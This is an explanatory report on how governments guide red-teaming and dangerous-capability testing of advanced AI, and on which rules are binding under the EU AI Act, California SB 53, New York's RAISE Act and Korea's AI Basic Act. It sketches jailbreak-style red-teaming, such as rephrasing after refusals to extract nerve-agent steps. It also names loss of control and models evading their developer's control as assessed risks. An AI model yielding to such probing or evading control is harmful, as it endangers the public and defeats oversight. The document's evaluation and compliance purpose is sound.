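# Government guidance on red-teaming and capability evaluation of advanced AI, and how it differs from binding rules

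## What government guidance on AI testing is and who writes it

Government guidance on AI testing consists of documents in which public agencies recommend how to test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. These models are large general-purpose systems that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train on huge amounts of text and code. Their abilities emerge in training instead of being programmed one at a time, so developers must test a new model to learn whether it can help someone break into a power company's network or culture a pathogen. Agencies in the United States, Britain, the European Union and several Asian countries have published advice on running such tests, and developers are free to ignore most of it. A smaller number of laws, including the EU's AI Act and some US state statutes, require some testing or reporting.

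### Capability evaluation, red-teaming and safeguard testing

A *capability evaluation* measures what a model can do, especially where the ability could cause serious harm. For example, an evaluator might give a model fifty programs, each with a known security flaw, and count how many it can write a working attack for. The score does not measure whether the model would agree to write an attack for a stranger, and evaluators often work around refusals so that they do not mistake unwillingness for inability.

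*Red-teaming* is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries. A red-teamer might pose as a chemistry teacher and try to get a chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, rephrasing the request after each refusal. A single success counts as a finding, even if two hundred earlier attempts failed.

*Safeguard testing* measures how well a particular safeguard works. The safeguard can be the model's training to refuse, a filter that screens the model's answers, or a system for monitoring accounts. An evaluator could test a filter by sending the model a thousand forbidden requests and a thousand innocent ones, then counting the forbidden requests that got through and the innocent ones that the filter blocked.

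People often test safeguards by red-teaming, so the terms overlap, and official usage has been loose. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", and the flaws it covers include discriminatory answers, unforeseen behaviour and deliberate misuse. In *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems*, Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2024) objected that practitioners were using the word for many distinct techniques, and asked the government to define them separately. They also wanted guidance on "adversary simulation", which means realistically imitating a determined and well-funded attacker and is far more expensive than a few hours of testing a chatbot.

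### Five kinds of instrument

Texts about these tests come in five kinds, and what a developer risks by ignoring one depends on the kind.

| Instrument | Who writes it | Whom it addresses | What follows if a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical guidance | A government agency or institute | Anyone who builds or tests models | Nothing under the document itself |
| Technical standard | Committees of a standards body such as ISO/IEC | Any organisation that chooses to adopt it | Usually nothing, unless a law or contract requires it |
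| Code of practice | In the EU's case, independent experts in a process that the European Commission organised | Providers of general-purpose AI models, who may sign | The provider has to show by other means that it meets the law |
| Contract or agreement | The parties | The parties | Whatever the terms provide, often only the end of the arrangement |
| Binding rule | A legislature, or an agency using power from a legislature | The persons or companies named in it | Orders or penalties from an enforcing body |

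A document's title often doesn't show which row it belongs in. The EU's Code of Practice of July 2025 sounds like advice, and signing it is optional, but a provider that doesn't sign must still meet its duties under the AI Act. It loses only one convenient way to show that it meets them. An agreement can be just as easy to misread, because entering it is voluntary but some of its terms may be binding afterwards.

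Agreements between government agencies also affect developers indirectly. The US government's AI testing centre has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the federal government. NIST, the centre's parent agency, says the agreement supports evaluating AI during procurement for USAi, a shared platform for federal agencies. A company with no legal duty to submit to testing may still face it when trying to sell to the government.

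### The bodies that write the documents

Most American guidance comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce. NIST does not license AI models and cannot fine anyone for a bad test. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned its specialist centre for advanced AI, the US AI Safety Institute, into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) told its staff and advisers that the centre would keep its place in the organisation. How much changed besides the name was open to interpretation. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the move as a continuation of the centre's core mission under a new name.

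Since autumn 2026 the centre has had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses the new official American term for AI, "super intelligence" or "SI". Its mandate, described on NIST's page of the same name, centres on voluntary arrangements. The centre helps write guidelines and best practices, assists industry with voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. These evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those from cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre also assesses foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour.

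CAISI's mandate also includes representing the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The body that writes much of the best-known voluntary testing guidance therefore also has the job of resisting some binding rules. This makes the centre unlikely to press other countries to turn its recommendations into law, but it is no reason to distrust its statistics.

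Britain's equivalent is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025. It tests advanced models, largely by agreement with their developers, and publishes its methods. It has also run joint tests with its American counterpart, including one before a model's release.

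Unlike the other bodies, the European Union's AI Office is also a regulator. Part of the European Commission, it oversaw the drafting of the Code of Practice and checks whether providers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act.

Japan, Singapore and Korea set up AI safety institutes in 2024. Japan placed its institute in a government agency for information technology, Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University, and Korea put its institute in a state electronics laboratory. The institutes do research, run tests and publish guidance, while ministries and regulators handle any enforcement.

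China issues guidance on AI testing mainly through TC260, a committee that writes national standards for cybersecurity and increasingly for AI. As a qualification to the table above, a TC260 standard can itself be a binding rule, because Chinese national standards may be either mandatory (with the prefix GB) or recommended (GB/T).

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science links national institutes. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, under an earlier name. Its members publish shared practices and open questions on measurement, but it has no authority over developers. ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations, develop AI standards through a joint committee in which national standards bodies vote. This process is slow compared with AI development, but the resulting standards are usually easier to write into a contract or regulation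 than a research institute's blog post.

### How a NIST document takes shape

NIST typically begins by asking for outside views. In December 2023 it published a request for information about its new AI assignments, and Ee and colleagues, who worked at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sent a reply. They asked NIST to define terms more clearly and to specify which outcomes an evaluation should look for while leaving the method open, arguing that rigid methods soon go out of date. NIST also gathers views at workshops. More than 400 people attended one on AI incidents in May 2026, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists their findings as material for later guidelines.

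An "initial public draft" comes next, with a deadline for comments. NIST released one, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November 2026 and is taking comments for 90 days, until 22 February 2027. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other resources they would have had. The comment period is shorter for NIST's new draft on attacks against AI systems (NIST, 2026), which was published on 9 November with comments due by 18 December. After the comment period, NIST may revise the draft and publish a final version, or release a second draft, as it did with its guidelines on misuse.

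NIST publishes drafts of its guidance and invites comments, much as a regulator does with a proposed rule. In the United States, administrative law generally requires this step for regulations but not for guidance. NIST consults largely because its documents depend on people choosing to use them. A final regulation takes legal force on its effective date, but finalizing a NIST guide on testing does not make it binding on private developers unless some law, contract or order gives it a role.

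### Executive Order 14110

President Biden gave NIST's guidance such a role in Executive Order 14110, issued on 30 October 2023. An executive order instructs federal agencies, and it can impose requirements on private companies only under a power that Congress has already granted. Order 14110 instructed agencies and also used an existing power to impose requirements on companies.

Section 4.1 gave the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST, 270 days to establish guidelines that would enable developers to conduct red-teaming tests, and to launch work on evaluating harmful capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. These duties applied only to the government. On 26 July 2024, the last day allowed, NIST released an initial draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, together with free software for measuring how attacks degrade an AI system.

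Section 4.2 of the order gave the Secretary 90 days to require companies to report on any "dual-use foundation model" they were developing or intended to develop. The order used that term for a broadly trained model, with at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), that performs well at tasks posing a serious security risk or could easily be modified to do so. A model met this definition even if it had safeguards, so one that could help a novice build a biological weapon still qualified if it had been trained to refuse.

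Companies had to describe their training plans, say who held the model's weights (its parameters) and how they guarded them, and hand over red-teaming results. Until the Secretary set better criteria, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second had to report those too. A cluster at that threshold, running at its theoretical maximum, would take 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform the 10^26 operations that marked the general threshold for models.

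Section 4.2 required companies to report the results of red-teaming "based on guidance developed by NIST", so the compulsory reports were to rely on a voluntary testing method. Until NIST had written the guidance, companies were to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and exploits, the use of software to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. Section 4.2 did not separately require companies to run these interim tests, so a company that had done little red-teaming would have had little to report.

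The legal power came from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct parts of private industry for national defence. According to Inside Government Contracts (2024), the specific tool was the industrial base survey, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asks companies what they make and hold. The bureau ran a pilot survey in January 2024, according to the law firm Baker Botts. In September it proposed a rule to make the reporting duty permanent, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

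Under the proposal, companies above the thresholds would have notified the bureau every quarter. According to JD Supra's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models*, they would have had 30 days to answer the bureau's questions and seven days to answer any follow-up, with possible civil or criminal penalties for failing to comply. The answers would have been confidential. The November 2024 copy of AGORA, a policy database, listed the rule as not yet final in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

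President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. This ended the president's instruction to collect reports and removed the order that the proposed rule was meant to carry out. Only Congress can repeal the Defense Production Act, so the revocation left it in place, and it did not by itself withdraw anything NIST had published. Three days later, Trump ordered officials to review everything done under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of American AI dominance (Federal Register, 2025). National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain* reported at the time that nobody could say how much work should stop.

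The guidance work proved more durable. The centre kept evaluating models and publishing on methods under its new names, because its work had never depended on anyone being required to report. The administration's own later order on advanced AI, number 14409 of June 2026, has agencies work with the private sector on AI security (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

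### From "AI" to "SI"

American government documents from late 2026 may refer to AI as "Super Intelligence" or "SI". President Trump had complained about the word "artificial" since at least July 2025, and Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, traces the campaign from those complaints to a speech at the United Nations on 22 September 2026. A week later, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence". Agencies are to use the new terms as far as the law permits.

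The new term does not indicate how capable a system is. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order's "SI" takes over the existing statutory definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter would seem to qualify, whereas in technical writing "superintelligence" usually means a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old wording unless someone amends them, and the firm warns that federal terms may come to differ from those in state laws, international standards and companies' own compliance programmes. The definition may also change, since *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's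 science adviser 60 days to draft a new legal one.

NIST has also changed its numbering. Earlier documents carry labels such as NIST AI 800-3, while the autumn 2026 drafts belong to a Special Publication series, SP 2400. Some new numbers resemble the old ones. The guide to attacks on AI systems, for example, was AI 100-2 and is now SP 2400-102. But SP 2400-801, the new draft on measuring uplift, is a different document from AI 800-1, the older guide to managing misuse risk.

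## Finding out which documents apply and which are binding

To find out whether a document binds a developer, someone has to read the text. Five questions usually settle it:

1. Whom does the document address? Some official texts give orders only to government agencies, and many laws cover only companies above a certain size.
2. Is the verb "shall" or "should"? In legal drafting "shall" and "must" create duties, "should" recommends and "may" permits.
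3. What triggers the duty? It could be the amount of computation used in training, a level of revenue, the release of a model or an accident.
4. Who enforces it?
5. What is the penalty for a breach?

NIST's testing guides are not binding because they are worded as recommendations. A law can also be less than fully binding on a particular company, for example if it gives the company a duty but penalizes only larger firms for breaching it.

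One document can mix duties with advice, so readers need to check the verb in each sentence. Under California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a developer "shall" publish a report on each new frontier model but is "encouraged, but not required" to bring its disclosures up to industry best practice. In EU laws, the numbered articles create duties, while the recitals at the front give reasons and help courts interpret the articles. The European Commission's *Recital 114*, the AI Act's recital on testing, mentions "internal or independent external testing". The article that creates the testing duty does not mention external testers, so it does not by itself oblige a developer to hire any.

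Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, binds the agencies it names but leaves developers free to decide whether to take part. The agencies must develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and design a voluntary framework for seeing certain models 30 days before release. Crowell's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the order imposes no safety testing and expressly disclaims any licensing or permit requirement. Developers may still feel some pressure to join, because the government is also a large customer.

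### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the only law discussed here that explicitly requires developers to test their models. It places light duties on every provider of a general-purpose AI model and heavier ones on providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

A model probably counts as general-purpose if it was trained with at least 10^23 operations and can perform a wide range of tasks. The figure comes from European Commission guidelines (described in Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). Providers of all such models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*), but these duties do not include testing for dangerous abilities.

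The heavier duties depend on Article 51. A model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes high-impact capabilities once cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 operations. The Commission can amend this threshold, but it was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which the Commission's *Article 51* reproduces.

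The threshold creates only a presumption. Under Article 52, a provider that reaches the threshold, or knows that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. It can argue in the notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation, so a developer just under 10^25 operations could still be subject to the rules.

Under Article 55, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing to identify and mitigate systemic risks. They must also assess and mitigate those risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

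*Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, makes testing compulsory but does not name a protocol or set a pass mark. It lets a provider rely on a code of practice to show compliance until a harmonised European standard is published. Most of the detail on what makes a good test therefore has to come from elsewhere.

Providers of models placed on the EU market on or after 2 August 2025 have had these duties since that day, but the duties only became enforceable on 2 August 2026, when the Commission, acting through its AI Office, gained its enforcement powers. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company that released one model in June 2025 and another in September 2025 could therefore face enforcement over the newer model while still having months to prepare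 the paperwork for the older one.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so €15 million is the maximum for providers with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. The Commission imposes these fines itself, not through the 27 national authorities. It can also demand access to a model for testing, and require a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

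It is hard to predict how readily the Commission will use these powers. In the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), officials call technical discussions with providers their "first tool of choice" and expect to continue them, keeping formal powers in reserve. A provider that falls short will probably hear from the AI Office's technical staff before it receives a fine, but its legal duty is the same whether or not the Commission uses its formal powers.

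### What the 2026 Omnibus postponed

The EU has delayed only part of the AI Act. The Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main rules for "high-risk AI systems", which are products or services put to sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants. General-purpose models with systemic risk are a separate category. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

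The Omnibus did not change the testing duty in Article 55 or the date when enforcement against providers of general-purpose models starts. A company that makes both a large model and a recruitment tool may therefore have a postponed deadline for the tool and a current one for the model. The Omnibus also added a ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material.

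### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It followed a stricter bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

The statute applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, so a developer that uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations on the original training run and 0.2 × 10^26 on later training is covered. A company that only builds an app on someone else's model is not a frontier developer.

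Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, mostly covering basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. The developer must also report critical safety incidents to the state and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds.

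"Large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year, have additional duties. They must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework covering ten subjects, including how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk and how they use outside assessors. With each new model, they must publish summaries of the risk assessments carried out under the framework and their results. They must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments of risk from their internal use of models.

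It is unclear whether SB 53 requires testing. The law names no test, method or pass mark, and it mainly requires developers to disclose their own testing policies. But the words "comply with" give those policies some legal force. If a company's framework promises a bioweapons evaluation before every release and the company then skips one, California's Attorney General can sue. If the framework had promised only to "consider" such an evaluation, the case would be much weaker. This approach suits a field where methods change every few months, but it also gives developers a reason to promise little. A court would have to decide how little a framework can contain and still meet the statute.

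The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can seek it. The penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, although some duties also cover smaller ones. A frontier developer with $100 million in revenue "shall" publish its transparency report, but it faces no civil penalty under that section if it doesn't. It could still face other legal action, such as a lawsuit from an employee it had punished for reporting a danger.

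### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it is not yet binding in early December 2026. Summaries written before spring 2026 are unreliable because the legislature has since replaced most of the text. Governor Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 on the understanding that it would be amended, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that they cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original sums, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The amendments also define large developers by revenue instead of computation.

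New York's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of California's SB 53, including the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. Both laws require a large developer to publish a framework and follow it, and neither prescribes a test. The RAISE Act also requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. California's list lacks that phrase, so New York's Attorney General could have a somewhat better argument against a vague framework.

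New York also requires something close to registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. The developer must also pay a share of the costs of the supervising office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services. The office can write further rules, so the duties could grow without a new statute. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, and exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

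Law firms' summaries are a quick introduction to these statutes, but they can obscure which developers a provision applies to. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) lists the million-dollar penalties among the provisions for all frontier developers. Under the statute, as in California, only large frontier developers face those penalties.

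### Illinois, and the federal challenge to state laws

Illinois became the third state with such a law on 6 July 2026. It is the first to require an annual independent audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, which is different from testing the model. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act* reports that the maximum penalties match New York's.

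No federal measure had displaced any of these state laws by early December 2026. A federal statute can override, or preempt, state law, but Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains that an executive order cannot do so on its own. President Trump's Executive Order 14365, of December 2025, instead pressures states. The Next Web (2026) reports that it created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and tied federal broadband money to states' restraint in regulating AI.

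In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a suit by the AI company xAI over Colorado's AI Act, arguing that the act's treatment of protected characteristics violates the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Cooper, Weaver and colleagues in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026). SB 53 and RAISE contain no comparable provisions, so a win in Colorado would not obviously carry over to them. A free-speech challenge would threaten them more directly, since both laws mostly compel companies to publish information. Manatt lists California's act among the task force's likely targets.

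Congress could settle the matter. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, but the draft has not passed. Under one of its own clauses, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. Until Congress passes such a law or a court rules against the state, a developer that stops complying because of an executive order takes a legal risk.

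### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act and the decree that fills in its details took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The act covers foreign companies whose AI systems may affect users in Korea. Eichen writes in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that a company with no address in the country must appoint a local representative if it has total annual revenue above 1 trillion won, AI-service revenue above 10 billion won, or at least a million daily users in Korea.

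South Korea's safety duties apply to "high-performance AI", meaning systems trained with at least 10^26 operations in total, and have no revenue threshold. The computation threshold comes from the ministry's draft decree, described in Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). Yoo (2025) reported in *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* that the ministry planned to finalise the decree largely as drafted. A developer near the threshold should still check the final Korean text, because the drafts let officials consider risk as well as computation.

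Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* appears to give the threshold in the wrong unit. It gives 10^26 operations *per second*, which would measure a computer's speed and is far beyond any existing data centre. Cooley describes the threshold as cumulative computation, which is also the kind of quantity used in the European and American laws.

South Korea's act requires operators of high-performance systems to manage risks and protect users throughout the system's life. This falls between the European and Californian approaches. The act does not order red-teaming or name an evaluation, but managing risks credibly is hard without running tests. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a hierarchy that runs from the act to the decree, then to ministry notices and finally to guidelines. The concrete methods and checklists are in the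 guidelines, which are not binding.

The act caps administrative fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and a company that neglects its safety duties would normally receive an order to correct the problem before any fine. The ministry promised to suspend fines while companies adjust. For a large developer, an official order and the publicity around it would matter far more than the fine.

### Britain and Japan

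Neither Britain nor Japan appears to have a law that makes developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. General British laws, such as those on data protection and online safety, also apply to AI products. Under Japan's 2025 AI promotion law, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate and advise, but there are no fines for refusing. A developer that sells only in these two countries would therefore have plenty of official advice on testing but be under very little legal compulsion to follow it.

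### The four laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26 |
| Revenue threshold | None | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | Over $500 million for the fuller duties | None for the safety duties |
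| Is testing itself required? | Yes, including adversarial testing | No named test; a large developer must follow its own published framework | As in California | Risk management, with no named test |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 30 million won |
| Who enforces it | European Commission | State Attorney General | State Attorney General; a state office for disclosure statements | Ministry of Science and ICT |
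| Start | August 2025; enforceable since August 2026; older models by August 2027 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 22 January 2026 |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in American law on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, and lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. Europe has gone further by requiring the tests themselves, and its threshold is ten times lower.

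### A worked example

Tarn is a hypothetical AI developer based in San Francisco. It trained its only large model with 3 × 10^26 operations and released it in October 2026. Tarn had $800 million in revenue in 2025 and has customers in the EU, California and Korea. It has no office in Korea and does not offer its model in New York.

Tarn's model used 30 times the computation that triggers the EU's presumption and three times the Californian and Korean thresholds. Tarn's revenue makes it a large frontier developer in California. The table shows Tarn's position in December 2026 and how that would change if it had earned $400 million.

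| Document | With $800 million in revenue | With $400 million in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding. Tarn must notify the Commission, evaluate and adversarially test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. | The same duties |
| SB 53: duties of every frontier developer | Binding. Tarn must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. | The same duties, but without the civil penalty |
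| SB 53: duties of large developers | Binding. Tarn must publish and follow a safety framework and summarise its risk assessments. | Do not apply |
| Korea's AI Basic Act | Binding. Tarn must manage risks, protect users and appoint a local representative. | The same safety duties; probably still a representative |
| RAISE Act | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| EU Code of Practice | Optional to sign | Optional to sign |
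| Executive Order 14409's access framework | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| NIST guides, UK AISI's published methods, Korean guidelines | Advice | Advice |

If Tarn's revenue halved, California would no longer require it to have a safety framework, but European law would still require it to test. California counts revenue from the preceding calendar year, so the change would take effect the following January. A developer that earned $800 million in 2025 and $400 million in 2026 stays "large" until the end of 2026.

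The maximum fines differ widely. In the EU, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. With $800 million in turnover, Tarn could be fined up to $24 million, which is more than €15 million at any exchange rate below $1.60 to the euro. With $400 million, 3% would be only $12 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. At the higher turnover, a violation could cost Tarn up to $1 million in California and about $20,000 in Korea. A compliance team that ranked the laws by fines alone would spend nearly all its time on Europe.

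If Tarn had trained its model with 6 × 10^25 operations, the model would be below the Californian and Korean thresholds, and Tarn's revenue would no longer matter in California. Tarn would not have to publish a safety framework in the United States. The model would still be at six times the EU's threshold, so Tarn would have to test it before selling it in Europe.

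## Choosing the risks to test and setting thresholds

Before testing a model, a developer has to decide which harms to look for and set a *threshold*, a result that would change its plans. For example, a company might decide to delay a release if the model can take over a simulated corporate network without human help. A company that picks its threshold after seeing the score can nearly always find a reason to go ahead. Official documents contain plenty of advice on choosing harms but almost none on where to set thresholds.

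### NIST's guide to misuse risk

The most detailed American guidance on this step is the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). It sets seven objectives and covers only deliberate misuse, such as using a model to plan a cyberattack, develop a chemical weapon or make sexual images of real people without their consent.

Work on Objective 1, identifying risks, starts before the model exists. The developer studies "proxy models", which are similar models already in use, to forecast what the new model will be able to do. It then writes *threat profiles*, which list a possible attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to the harm, the tasks the model could help with, and the harm itself. One ability may need several profiles, since a criminal gang and a foreign intelligence service, for example, would use automated bug-finding differently.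 For each profile, the developer estimates likelihood and impact, counting only the *marginal risk*, which is the risk the model adds beyond that of the tools an attacker already has.

In Objective 2, the planning stage, the developer matches each expected ability to safeguards, and writes down its criteria and what it will do if later tests show that the safeguards are inadequate. The guide measures adequacy against the organisation's own "risk tolerances", which may reflect legal duties. It does not suggest how high those tolerances should be, although a threshold would naturally belong at this stage.

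Under Objective 3, if a model is safe only as long as outsiders can't get hold of it, the developer should build it only once the risk of theft is low enough, and should adjust or halt the work if that risk rises.

Under Objective 4, the guide recommends starting with cheap automated tests, which may be enough to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and moving to more precise, expensive ones if the results are unclear or worrying. Under Objective 5, the developer should estimate the risk that remains with safeguards in place, and consider changing or delaying the release if it can't manage that risk. It should also consider a "margin of safety", because attackers keep learning after release, and a wider margin where the potential harm is more serious or the estimate is less certain.

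Objective 6 is to monitor for misuse, and Objective 7 is to disclose how the company manages risk. Monitoring also matters for thresholds, because real cases of misuse show whether the original threat profiles were accurate.

An appendix on chemistry and biology sorts model abilities by how much legitimate use they have. Reviewing literature and planning experiments are "mixed dual-use", detailed laboratory help is "high-impact dual-use", and help with spreading a toxic agent is "predominantly harmful". The suggested controls get stricter with each category, from basic identity checks to highly restricted access. Developers can use these categories to decide which abilities to examine most closely, but the appendix doesn't specify how good a model has to be at laboratory troubleshooting before the stricter controls should apply.

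The guide appears to have remained a draft. Consultation on the second version closed on 15 March 2025, according to the technology policy database Digital Policy Alert. NIST's list of announcements, which runs to November 2026, shows neither a final version nor a replacement. Part of the reason may be that Executive Order 14110, which the draft cites as part of its basis, was revoked in the month the draft came out. Developers can still use the method, but they shouldn't present it as NIST's settled advice.

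### The Code of Practice's risks and tiers

The EU's Code of Practice turns a similar procedure into commitments for the providers that sign it, and it fixes part of the list of risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, meaning large-scale, sophisticated attacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure
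- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

Loss of control is the clearest difference from NIST's guide, since it needs no malicious user.

Signatories must also look for risks beyond these four. They list possible harms to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then work out which ones are systemic. A systemic risk comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely.

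For each systemic risk, the provider develops scenarios of how the harm could occur. It models them using test results and other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate may be a number or a qualitative rating.

The provider then defines *risk tiers*, which are measurable levels of model ability. At least one tier must be a level that the model has not reached, so that the provider considers the next level of danger in advance. For risks outside the compulsory four, it can use other criteria if tiers don't suit. Finally, it decides whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, allowing a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements in the model and safeguards that fail. It may go ahead only if they are acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market, and assess the risks again.

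The provider also defines what counts as "acceptable". CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the main protection is that providers define the criteria beforehand, so they can't loosen them to suit a particular release. This works only if the original criteria were demanding. A provider could set its tiers so high that no model it plans to build will reach them, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the provider had not justified those tiers.

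### What SB 53 counts as catastrophic

California's SB 53 puts numbers on the harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident) but not on the model's abilities. The incident counts only if the model has done at least one of three things:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
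- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form without a model. It also excludes harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not contribute materially to that harm.

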